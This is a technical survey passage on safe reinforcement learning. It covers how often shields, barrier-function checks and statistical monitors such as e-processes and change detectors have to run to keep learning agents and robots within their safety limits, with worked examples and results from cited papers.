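Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at v = 2 m/s and can brake at a = 4 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 0.5 m to stop. If the shield runs every 0.1 s and lets the robot drive on, the robot covers another 0.2 m before the shield can make it brake. The shield must therefore stop the robot from driving on at full speed when it is less than 0.7 m from the wall. With a check every 0.5 s, the robot covers 1 m between checks, and the limit rises to 1.5 m. For a check interval T,

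distance needed = vT + v²/(2a)

The robot can also get closer to the wall by driving more slowly. At 1 m from the wall, the formula allows up to 2.46 m/s with a check every 0.1 s, but only 1.46 m/s with a check every 0.5 s.

These figures assume a constant speed between checks, but an exploring agent might accelerate. If a robot starts at 2 m/s and can accelerate at 4 m/s² until the next check, it needs 0.94 m with the shorter interval and 3.5 m with the longer one.

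In the icy grid from the first section, the designer doubled the check interval and changed nothing else, so half of the edge moves went unchecked. A safety margin can account for these moves, but the shield then blocks actions that more frequent checks would have allowed. A longer interval therefore leads to either more violations or more blocked actions.

### Staying safe between two measurements

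A control barrier function is a score h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is unsafe. To keep the score from becoming negative, a controller usually enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The score may fall quickly when it is high, but only slowly when it is close to zero, and at zero it may not fall at all.

To apply this to the robot, assume it can change its speed instantly, up to 2 m/s. Let the score h be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(h) = 5h. The score falls at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 5h. The robot may drive at full speed until it is 40 cm from the wall, and at up to 1 m/s when it is 20 cm away.

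A computer can enforce the condition only when it measures the state, and it then holds the chosen speed until the next measurement. If it checks every 0.5 s, a robot 40 cm from the wall can pass the check at 2 m/s and hit the wall 0.2 s later.

The extra margin that prevents this follows in three steps:

1. If the state changes at a speed of at most F, it moves by at most FT before the next check.
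2. Call dh/dt + α(h) the slack in the condition. If each unit of movement reduces the slack by at most L, the slack shrinks by at most LFT between checks.
3. The check therefore has to require dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + LFT. The slack then stays at or above zero until the next check.

For the robot, L = 5 and F = 2, so the condition becomes v ≤ 5h − 10T = 5(h − 2T). The robot has to stop 2T metres from the wall, which is 20 cm with a check every 0.1 s and 1 m with a check every 0.5 s. These are the same extra distances as in the braking example.

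Many designers skip the margin and rely on fast sampling. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, show that faster sampling makes violations smaller but may not eliminate them. In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, a car that started on the safety boundary crossed it at every sampling frequency they plotted. They recommend enforcing a stricter condition at each sample, which protects the original safe set.

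### A margin that shrinks with the square of the interval

The margin LFT is often larger than necessary. It keeps the barrier condition true at every moment between checks, whereas safety only requires the score to stay non-negative. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, use this difference to derive a smaller margin. (They define h with the opposite sign, which does not affect the argument.)

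Suppose the rate dh/dt can drop by at most M per second. After a time τ, the score is then at most ½Mτ² below the value that its initial rate would predict. Breeden and colleagues require at each check that

dh/dt ≥ −γh/T + ½MT

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Until the next check, the score is therefore at least (1 − γτ/T)h + ½Mτ(T − τ). Neither term can be negative while τ is between 0 and T, so the state remains safe.

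This condition may keep the agent out of a strip where the score is below MT²/(2γ). In the simplified robot example, the speed is constant between checks, so M = 0 and the strip disappears. With γ = 1 and a check every 0.5 s, a robot 40 cm from the wall may drive at 0.8 m/s, because it reaches the wall just as the next check stops it. If a slope could change its speed at up to 4 m/s² between checks, the strip would be 50 cm wide at that interval but only 2 cm wide with a check every 0.1 s. Checking five times as often makes the strip 25 times narrower but the linear margin only five times smaller.

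Breeden and colleagues compared several margins on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows the smallest possible width of the strip next to the obstacle, measured in the score, for three of the methods.

| Method | Check every 0.1 s | Every 0.01 s | Every 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier formula | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Linear margin | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
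| Quadratic margin | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier margin grows linearly with the interval only when the interval is very short, although they describe its growth as linear. The formula contains an exponential term, which makes the margin useless for this vehicle at an interval of 0.1 s.

The next simulation added a second obstacle, which left a corridor only 0.3 units wide. The vehicle was checked every 0.1 s and could travel 0.5 units between checks at top speed. It drove through the corridor with the quadratic margin, but all the other methods made it stop. The simulations used exact equations of motion and no learning agent. In reinforcement learning, the designer would have to estimate M, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee.

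The interval also has an upper limit, because the controller must be able to satisfy the stricter condition. If the strongest available control exceeds the original requirement by m, the extra term ½MT must not exceed m, so T can be at most 2m/M. The proof by Breeden and colleagues sets a second limit, which depends on γ. With a longer interval, the agent could be in a safe state where no action passes the check.

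### A shield that runs faster than the agent

The margin depends on how often the shield runs, and the shield can run more often than the agent chooses actions. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents such a shield for a robot arm that works next to a person. In its example, the agent chooses a new target position for the arm's joints five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times.

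On each run, the shield checks the next 4 ms of the intended movement, followed by a failsafe trajectory that would bring the arm to a complete stop. It calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be during that time, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the next 4 ms of the movement. Otherwise, it follows the failsafe trajectory that the shield verified on its previous run. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so it will be stationary before any contact, though the person can still walk into it.

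If the shield ran only when the agent chose an action, each check would have to cover 200 ms of movement plus the braking time, and the person could come 40 cm closer in those 200 ms. The fast shield checks every 4 ms, during which the person can come only 8 mm closer, so it can let the arm work much nearer to the person.

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) extend this design to other robots. They note that a shield is less restrictive when it runs more often than the agent acts, because it can permit an action that may become dangerous later and then quickly revoke it.

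The disadvantage is that the shield may interrupt an action halfway through. Sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the robot, and the robot needs time to recover from a complete stop. Thumm and colleagues therefore add a slower check at the start of each action, which tests the entire action followed by a stop. If the action might trigger the failsafe controller, the program changes it in one of two ways:

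- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes the slower check. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
- Proactive projection keeps the intended direction but shortens the movement so that it ends before the obstacle. If the robot is already too close to the obstacle, it moves to the nearest point outside the danger area.

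The fast shield keeps running in both cases, so safety does not depend on the slower check.

Replacement and projection were both tested on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. With only the fast shield, the robot made a failsafe stop in 2.5% of the agent's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Adding either method reduced this to about 0.25%, or about one stop instead of ten in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly.

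Projection worked better in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. It greatly reduced failsafe stops and earned slightly less reward than the fast shield alone. Replacement helped less because the random search often failed to find an action that passed. The fast shield prevented all collisions in these tasks, but unlike the agent, it received the exact positions of the obstacles.

The tenfold reduction applies only to failsafe stops. The slower check also intervenes when it replaces an action, so the overall intervention rate may have fallen much less. The kind of intervention clearly improved, since the robot more often changes course before it starts moving and less often brakes partway through a movement.

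### Checking only when something has changed

A fixed interval has to be short enough for the most dangerous situation, so it wastes checks when the agent is far from danger. Event-triggered control runs the check only when the state has changed enough to matter, and the controller holds its last output until then.

Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, start with a trigger that fires when

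ι(|e|) = σα(h)

Here e is the change in the state since the last check, and ι(|e|) is the most that this change can weaken the barrier condition. The constant σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weakening the trigger tolerates. Near the boundary, α(h) is small, so even a slight change triggers a check.

For the simplified robot, ι(|e|) = 5|e|. With σ = 0.5, the trigger fires when the distance the robot has moved since the last check reaches half its current distance to the wall. If the robot drives straight at the wall, the barrier condition slows it down as it gets closer, and the time between checks never falls below about 0.07 s.

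But if the robot drives parallel to the wall at 2 m/s, it does not have to slow down. The trigger fires every 50 ms at 20 cm from the wall, every 5 ms at 2 cm, and every 0.5 ms at 2 mm. Taylor and colleagues prove that the gaps between checks can shrink towards zero, using the example of a point that circles inside a disc while it drifts towards the edge. No real computer could keep up with these checks.

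Their solution is to require a barrier function with a constant reserve c, so that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + c − ι(|e|)

In its simplest form, the new trigger fires when ι(|e|) = σc, where σ can now be as high as 1. The threshold σc does not shrink near the boundary. If the state changes at a speed of at most F, and ι grows by at most L per unit of change, the time between checks is at least σc/(LF). In a simulation of the circling point, both triggers kept the system safe, but only the new one kept the time between checks above a minimum.

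If the barrier function has no such reserve, the designer can create one by treating a slightly larger set of states as safe. Suppose the designer lets h fall to −0.02 in the robot example, which moves the boundary by 2 cm. This gives c = 0.1 and, with σ = 1, a minimum gap of 0.1/(5 × 2) = 0.01 s, which is the time the robot takes to travel 2 cm at 2 m/s. To protect the real wall, the designer must place the original boundary 2 cm in front of it. Event-triggered checks save work in open space, but near the boundary they need the same kind of margin as checks at a fixed interval.

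They also need continuous monitoring. The controller recalculates its output less often, but a sensor has to keep tracking the state to detect when the trigger condition is met.

A trigger can also determine when to update the model. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The safety condition works only if the estimated effect of the controls is larger than the possible error in that estimate. When the ratio of effect to error falls towards 1, the program collects new data and updates the model. While collecting data, it may apply stronger controls in a safe direction, because data collected with the controls at zero contain no information about their effect. Lederer and colleagues prove that there is a positive minimum time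 between updates, and they tighten the barrier condition to account for the sampling interval.

### Letting the agent choose the interval

In self-triggered control, the controller decides at each check when to make the next one, so nothing has to monitor the state in between. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose both its action and the time of the next check. They tested it on three simulated balancing tasks: an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

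The agent chooses from eight intervals, from 0.05 to 0.40 s for the pendulum and from 0.04 to 0.32 s for the other two systems. It earns reward for stability and for long intervals. At each decision, a safeguard predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeds a limit (8.6° for the pendulum), a backup controller takes over, the interval drops to the minimum, and the agent loses 100 points of reward.

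The table compares the average intervals in seconds. The classical rule uses a standard controller and picks the longest interval at which its model predicts the system will settle fast enough.

| Method | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned actions and intervals, with safeguard | 0.385 | 0.308 | 0.281 |
| Learned actions and intervals, no safeguard | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
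| Learned actions, fixed interval, with safeguard | 0.118 | 0.320 | 0.278 |
| Classical rule | 0.202 | 0.212 | 0.080 |

Without the safeguard, the agent's average interval over three training runs was shorter in all three tasks. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the safeguard helps the agent learn to act less often. But they removed the override and the penalty together, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. In a separate test, they kept a penalty for predicted violations but removed the override. The intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the full method, and on the quadrotor the tilt exceeded the limit in 35% of time steps.

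The evidence that the interval has to vary is weaker. Haroon and colleagues point out that the standard controller failed within a few seconds on all three systems when it used a fixed interval equal to the learned average, but that controller was not trained for long intervals. They also trained an agent to choose only its actions at a fixed interval, and those results show that variable timing was essential only on the pendulum. There, the safeguard intervened in 80.6% of steps and repeatedly shortened the interval, which brought the average down from 0.40 to 0.118 s. On the cart, the agent used the longest interval throughout and never needed the safeguard. On the quadrotor, the fixed interval was only 4% shorter than the learned average from the same training run.

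Longer intervals also made control less precise. Over a 50-second episode, the reported deviations correspond to a typical pendulum tilt of about 5° with the learned method and 0.2° with the classical rule. The learned method stays within the limit but uses much more of the margin.

The quality of the safeguard therefore matters, and its guarantee is limited. Haroon and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, the backup controller does not increase a combined measure of the system's deviation from balance. They acknowledge that the tilt itself could still exceed its limit. The safeguard also predicts the tilt only at the end of the interval, so it could miss a brief peak before then. On a fourth system, a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, even the linear guarantee does not hold at the shortest interval. The trained agent still averaged 0.302 s between decisions without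 triggering the safeguard in any of the reported tests, but these results don't establish how it would behave under other conditions.

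## How often can a statistical test be run before false alarms mislead it?

Each time a program repeats a statistical test on the agent's growing record, it risks another false alarm. A significance test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the program runs it once.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when doctors test the accumulating results of a trial several times and stop at the first significant difference. The table assumes the two treatments are equally good, so every significant difference is a false alarm.

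| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm at 5% per look | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

After 1,000 looks the chance of a false alarm is 53%, and with endless looks a false alarm is certain. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance for five looks is lower because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. Pocock assumed a normally distributed measurement, but he notes that other kinds of data give broadly similar results.

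The stricter significance levels can change a conclusion. Pocock applied them to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks at the data. The last comparison was significant at 5% but not at the stricter 1.58% level, so he called the advantage of one drug combination interesting but inconclusive.

This correction works only if someone fixes the number of looks in advance. That is awkward for a learning agent, because nobody knows whether it will need 500 episodes or 50,000.

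### How long a clean record has to be

Testing more often also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose an agent must keep its risk of a violation below 1% per episode and has had no violations so far. If its true risk were 1%, the probability of n episodes without a violation would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Ruling out a 1% risk at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 episodes without a violation. Ruling out a 20% risk takes 14, and ruling out a 0.1% risk takes almost 3,000.

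A plan that tolerates one violation needs 473 episodes instead of 299. But the program can't start with the shorter plan and switch to the longer one after a violation, because an agent with a 1% risk would then have two chances to pass and would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### A score that allows any number of looks

An e-process is a running, non-negative score of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever someone stops the test, even if they use the data so far to decide when to stop. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) relates this to betting. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

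Ville's inequality turns the score into a test. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. When α is 0.05, the score is like the holdings of a gambler who stops as soon as she has 20 euros. If she had more than a 5% chance of getting there, her expected holdings would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1 euro, which the definition rules out.

Take a risk bound of λ = 0.2. The hypothesis is that the agent meets it, so the chance of a violation in each episode is at most 0.2, whatever happened before. The score starts at 1. The program doubles it after a violation, multiplies it by 0.75 after a safe episode, and raises an alarm at 20. If the chance of a violation is p, the expected factor is

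2p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 1.25p

This equals 1 at p = 0.2 and is smaller for any lower p. An agent that meets the bound therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm, even if training never ends and the program checks after every episode.

Now suppose the true rate is 0.4. The expected factor is 1.25, but a few runs with many violations pull that average up. Logarithms give a better idea of typical growth, because they turn the product of factors into a sum. The natural logarithm of the score rises by an average of

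0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.105

per episode. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 29 episodes, including some 12 violations. The exact average is slightly higher, between 29 and 35, because the score usually jumps past 20 rather than landing on it. The fastest possible alarm comes after five violations in a row, when the score is 32.

Being able to check the e-process at any time makes each check slightly less sensitive. A conventional test run only once, after 50 episodes, needs 16 violations to reject a violation rate of 0.2 at the 5% level, while the e-process needs 18.

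### What a longer interval adds to the delay

The guarantee still holds if the program checks the score only every tenth episode, but alarms come later. If the program records whether the score has reached 20 since the last check, the delay is about 4.5 episodes on average and nine at most. At a violation rate of 0.4, the average delay adds about two violations. If the program compares only the current score with 20, it can miss a crossing, because a score of 24, for example, drops to 18 after one safe episode.

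With an inspection every 100 episodes, most alarms would come at episode 100, although the evidence is typically sufficient after about 30. Updating this score takes one multiplication, so inspecting less often saves almost no computing time.

Raising the alarm level from 20 to 100 lowers the limit on false alarms from 5% to 1% and also lengthens the typical delay at a rate of 0.4, but only by about half, from 29 to 44 episodes.

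The choice of factors can have a larger effect. The factors 2 and 0.75 are the ratios 0.4/0.2 and 0.6/0.8, which compare how likely each outcome is at a rate of 0.4 with how likely it is at 0.2. A test with these factors detects a rate of 0.4 quickly but is poor at detecting smaller excesses. The corresponding factors for a rate of 0.3 are 1.5 and 0.875. The table gives the approximate number of episodes before an alarm at 20.

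| True violation rate | Factors 2 and 0.75 | Factors 1.5 and 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | may never happen | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 456 | 106 |
| 0.4 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 16 |

An agent with a true rate of 0.25 breaks its requirement, but with the larger factors its score tends towards zero, as it does at any true rate below about 0.293. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe. To certify safety, the program has to bet against the hypothesis that the agent is unsafe, as *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) does for language models.

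Certification also requires choosing the factors that multiply the score. To rule out a 1% risk, the boldest bet multiplies the score by 1/0.99 after each safe episode and by 0 after a violation. The score reaches 20 after 299 safe episodes, the same number as before, but a single violation leaves it at 0 permanently. A more cautious bet that only halves the score after a violation needs 595 safe episodes, plus about 138 more for each violation.

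All these guarantees depend on the expected factor being at most 1, and even a small excess compounds over episodes. Suppose a faulty sensor raises the recorded violation rate of a borderline agent from 20% to 20.1%. The expected factor becomes 1.00125, which grows to about 3.5 over 1,000 episodes, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 17%. Massiani and colleagues show that when scores have estimation errors of this kind, the guarantee can hold approximately up to a limited horizon, which gets longer as the error shrinks.

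### What learning does to the test

The 29-episode delay is for a constant violation rate, but a learning agent's policy changes between episodes. The limit on false alarms still holds, because the expected factor is at most 1 in any episode where the current policy meets the bound. The delay, though, can become much longer.

Suppose the agent has a violation rate of 0.1 for 100 episodes, and then an update raises it to 0.4. By the time of the update, the score has typically fallen to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. It then takes about 210 episodes to climb to 20, compared with 29 from a fresh start, so the old policy's good record delays detection of the new policy's violations. A pooled count of violations has the same weakness, and it can also cause the opposite error by making an improved policy look unsafe because of old violations.

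Some tests pool old and new behaviour on purpose. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes one for classifiers that keep adapting to new data. It checks whether the average risk of all versions so far exceeds the original model's risk by more than a set tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds however the model adapts, but an average reacts slowly. If an agent has a violation rate of 5% for 300 episodes and 40% afterwards, its average stays below 20% for another 225 episodes, so even a perfect test with a 20% threshold should not raise an alarm until then.

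The program could instead reset the score to 1 after each policy update, but each reset adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 tests at 5% each, an agent that always meets the bound has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Ji and Filieri's Beta-distribution test restarts after each offline phase, and each restart also adds a new chance of error.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao and colleagues suggest splitting one allowance among all the tests. If 20 tests share 5% equally, each gets 0.25% and must reach 400, which takes about 57 episodes at a rate of 0.4. If the number of tests is unknown, the program can halve the allowance each time, giving the first test 2.5% and the second 1.25%. The twentieth test would then need about 161 episodes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking allowances make later tests less sensitive.

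Frequent resets can also prevent detection. At a rate of 0.4, the score is typically only about 8 after 20 episodes. If the policy changes every 20 episodes and each change triggers a reset, many unsafe policies will never cause an alarm.

### Restarting without a schedule

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine e-processes that start at different times. In one version, the program replaces any score below 1 with 1 before it applies the next factor:

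new score = factor × max(old score, 1)

A long safe period can no longer push the score towards zero, and the program doesn't need a record of when the policy changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a related method that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm as soon as any of these tests does.

These detectors have a weaker guarantee because the restarted score will eventually produce a false alarm if monitoring never ends. Shin and colleagues therefore limit how often false alarms happen. They prove that, as long as nothing has changed, the expected score when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations up to then. If the program stops when the score reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 episodes. An alarm level of 20 would guarantee an average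 of only 20 episodes.

One example of the method uses the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The detector tested for a rise in the team's average points margin from −1 or less to more than 1, and was set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

For the agent with a violation rate of 0.4, an alarm level of 1,000 gives a typical delay of about 66 episodes, even after a long safe period. No test could shorten this delay by much. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that when false alarms are rare, the worst-case delay can't be much shorter than the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by an information distance. In this example, that distance is again 0.105 per episode, so doubling the average time between false alarms adds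 only about seven episodes of delay.

This kind of guarantee suits checks whose alarms trigger extra training, where an occasional false alarm wastes only computing time. If an alarm shuts the system down permanently, a limit on the chance of any false alarm is more appropriate.

### Guaranteed detection discards some safe actions

The score with factors 2 and 0.75 may never detect an agent that is only slightly too risky. The test in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) guarantees detection even at the limit, but it also discards some safe actions. The paper studies a multi-armed bandit, a simplified learning problem without states in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several machines, and each use has a safe or an unsafe result.

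If the designer accepts only flawless machines, the program can discard a machine at its first failure. A machine that fails 1% of the time would then last 100 uses on average. More realistically, the designer requires a success rate of at least μ and adds a slack ε. The program keeps a score for each machine and updates it after each use. It multiplies the score by the probability of the result if the success rate were μ, divided by the probability of the same result if the rate were μ + ε. If the score reaches 1/α, the program discards the machine permanently. With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a failure doubles the score and a success multiplies it by about 0.947.

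Castellano and colleagues prove that the program eventually discards every machine with a success rate of μ or less. The expected number of uses before it does so is at most

1 + ln(1/α)/D, where D = μ ln(μ/(μ + ε)) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ − ε))

For α = 0.05, this gives about 146 uses, during which a machine with a 10% failure rate fails about 15 times. Reducing the slack to 0.02 raises the limit to about 1,180 uses. By contrast, an agent that looks for the single best machine must keep trying inferior ones indefinitely, although less and less often.

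Each machine with a success rate of at least μ + ε has a probability of at least 1 − α of never being discarded. This guarantee doesn't cover machines with success rates between μ and μ + ε. In the example, the score rises on average for every machine with a success rate below about 92.8%, so the program will eventually discard a machine that succeeds 92% of the time, even though it meets the 90% requirement.

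A test of the method used 1,000 machines with success rates spread evenly between 80% and 100%, set μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, and averaged the results over 16 runs. The program eventually discarded all the unsafe machines, on average sooner than the limit because many of them were well below 90%. Larger values of α and ε led to faster detection but left fewer safe machines. More than a quarter of the machines that meet the requirement in this test have success rates between 90% and 92.8%, a range in which the program is certain to discard them.

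### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

Cao and colleagues use an e-process within a single episode to test a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function B(x) that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. High values of B mean danger, unlike high values of the control barrier functions in the previous section. If B meets all three conditions, the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most B's value at the start, so starting at B = 0.05 limits the risk to 5%. A certificate learned from data may not meet the third condition everywhere, and a change in the environment can also cause that condition to fail.

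At each step, the program multiplies its score by 1 + bδ, where δ is the latest change in B and b is the size of the bet. It calculates b from earlier changes, giving more weight to recent ones, and sets b to 0 when they add up to a decrease. It also keeps b at or below 1/B so the score can't become negative.

The alarm level can vary during the episode. At step t of at most K steps, it is

a^(K−t)/α

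With a = 1, the alarm level stays at 1/α. With a above 1, it starts higher and falls to 1/α, so early alarms need stronger evidence. With a below 1, it starts lower, which allows earlier detection but weakens the limit on false alarms. Cao and colleagues prove that no boundary can avoid this trade-off, because if the alarm level falls below 1/α at any step, some valid score will produce false alarms with a probability above α.

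They tested each certificate, valid or invalid, from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs per state, K = 400 and α = 5%. The table's last column shows the share of starting states from which an invalid certificate caused alarms more often than the limit guaranteed for a valid one.

| Boundary | Alarm level, start to end | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Highest measured false-alarm rate | Starting states with excess alarms |
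|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours early alarms | 7 to 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% | 80.6% |
| Constant | 20 | 5% | 0.9% | 79.0% |
| Favours late alarms | 1,092 to 20 | 5% | 0.1% | 78.4% |

The boundary made little difference to how many starting states showed a problem, but a higher boundary delayed the alarms. The betting rule had a much larger effect. A simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when B reaches 1/α times its starting value, showed excess alarms from only 24% to 28% of the same states.

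The delay had more serious consequences on a simulated robot arm. A pretrained model controlled the arm from camera images and written instructions, and an alarm stopped the arm. Cao and colleagues set α to 10% and ran 180 episodes with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push.

| Boundary | Episodes with an alarm | Arm left its safe workspace | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 46.1% | 6.7% |
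| Favours early alarms | 76.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Constant | 72.8% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Favours late alarms | 35.0% | 36.1% | 6.7% |

Evaluating the certificate and updating the score took an average of 0.43 ms per step. The arm receives a command every 50 ms, so running the monitor at every step uses less than 1% of the available time.

None of the boundaries caused an alarm in 30 fault-free episodes. But by the calculation for clean records, 30 episodes rule out only false-alarm rates above about 9.5%. The boundary that favours early alarms has a guaranteed upper limit of about 27% on its false-alarm rate in this setting.

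An alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that harm is imminent. In one simulated system, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid and 47% of episodes triggered an alarm, but the system never left its safe states. The robot arm also stayed in its workspace in all 30 episodes with a 10-newton push, although half of them triggered an alarm. Stopping the arm after these alarms reduced completed tasks from 12 to 10. In other episodes, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

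Early alarms can also leave too little data for learning. After collecting three episodes with a given fault, the program estimated how the arm responded to commands and corrected the policy's outputs. With the boundary that favours early alarms, the correction raised the share of completed tasks from 6.7% to 56.1%. But for two of the rotation faults in a task with a bowl, the alarms came after only 23 to 38 steps, and the corrected policy succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes. With the constant boundary, the program collected more data before each alarm, and the corrected policy succeeded in 16 of 20. The program made these corrections between episodes, and Cao and colleagues leave the extension to safe reinforcement learning for future work.

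## How strict can a shield be before it blocks acceptable actions?

A shield, unlike a statistical test, has to judge each action before its outcome is known. A probabilistic shield scores the action by its risk of a later violation, assuming the agent follows the safest possible policy afterwards.

Suppose a drone flies through a gap. It has a 10% chance of drifting into gusty air, where even the safest route ends in a crash 20% of the time. Otherwise it reaches open sky, where it can avoid all risk. The action's score is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. This is a best case, since the real risk is higher if the drone doesn't take the safest route through the gusts.

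### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold permits every action whose score is below a fixed limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their shield permits an action if

δ × score of the action ≤ lowest score in that state

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Another version permits any action whose score exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed margin.

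The table applies all three rules to a choice between actions A, B and C.

| State | Scores of A, B, C | Absolute limit of 5% | Relative, δ = 0.4 | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1%, 2%, 6% | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Dangerous | 10%, 11%, 30% | none | A, B | A, B |
| Calm | 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% | A, B, C | A | A, B, C |

The rules agree in the ordinary state but not in the others. In the dangerous state, the absolute limit blocks every action. In the calm state, the relative rule blocks an action with a risk of one in a thousand, because the safest action has zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero. Heck and colleagues found the same problem in all four of their benchmarks. The agent could avoid all risk from the start, so the relative shield blocked every risky choice whatever the value of δ.

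Jansen and colleagues prefer a relative rule because in some states every action carries a large risk. If the agent stops making progress during a run, their program lowers δ slightly to permit more actions and restores it once the agent is progressing again.

A shield can block actions without reducing reward. Jansen and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man for 300 episodes with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its games with the shield and 4% without. In a simulated warehouse, they varied how many crossings near the exit were shielded. The average score was −186 with no shielded crossings, −28 with two and 420 with eight, and shielding still more positions made little difference. In both tasks a collision carried a 500-point penalty and ended the episode, so the actions the shield blocked were often bad for the reward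 too.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the episode

As in the icy grid example, small risks add up over an episode even when each action passes the check. If an agent has a 1% risk of a violation at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The remedy is to divide the risk bound λ among the steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on each other. So if the safest policy carries no risk, the episode stays within its bound as long as the extra risks that the agent accepts at each step add up to no more than λ. An even split over n decisions allows λ/n for each, the kind of limit that Goodall and Belardinelli's method enforces. If the safest policy does carry risk, the designer has to subtract that risk from λ before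 dividing it.

When more decisions share one risk allowance, each has a stricter limit. With an allowance of λ = 10%, each decision may carry a risk of 2.5% if there are four decisions, 0.1% if there are 100, and 0.01% if there are 1,000.

Whether this makes the agent more cautious depends on where the risk comes from. If it builds up over time, as it does for a drone in gusty wind, a move that lasts half as long carries about half the risk, so doubling the number of decisions changes little. But suppose a robot crosses a road once, at a risk of 0.15%. The shield allows the crossing with 50 decisions per episode, when the limit is 0.2%, but blocks it with 100 decisions, when the limit is 0.1%.

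Only new risky choices use up the risk allowance. Rechecking an approved action uses no more of it if the shield can only interrupt that action to switch to a safer one. Designers can therefore run such a shield more often without tightening its limit.

An even split also leaves some of the allowed risk unused. In the icy grid from the first section, an episode has 20 moves and λ is 10%, so each move is allowed a 0.5% risk. The shield then blocks every move along the edge, since each has a 3% risk of a fall, while the shares for moves away from the pit go unused. Yet three edge moves have a total risk of only 8.7%, which is within the bound.

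### An allowance that follows the agent

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the unused allowance carry over. Their shield keeps a violation budget, which works as follows:

1. The budget starts at λ.
2. At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a new budget for every state that the action could lead to. No budget may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in that state.
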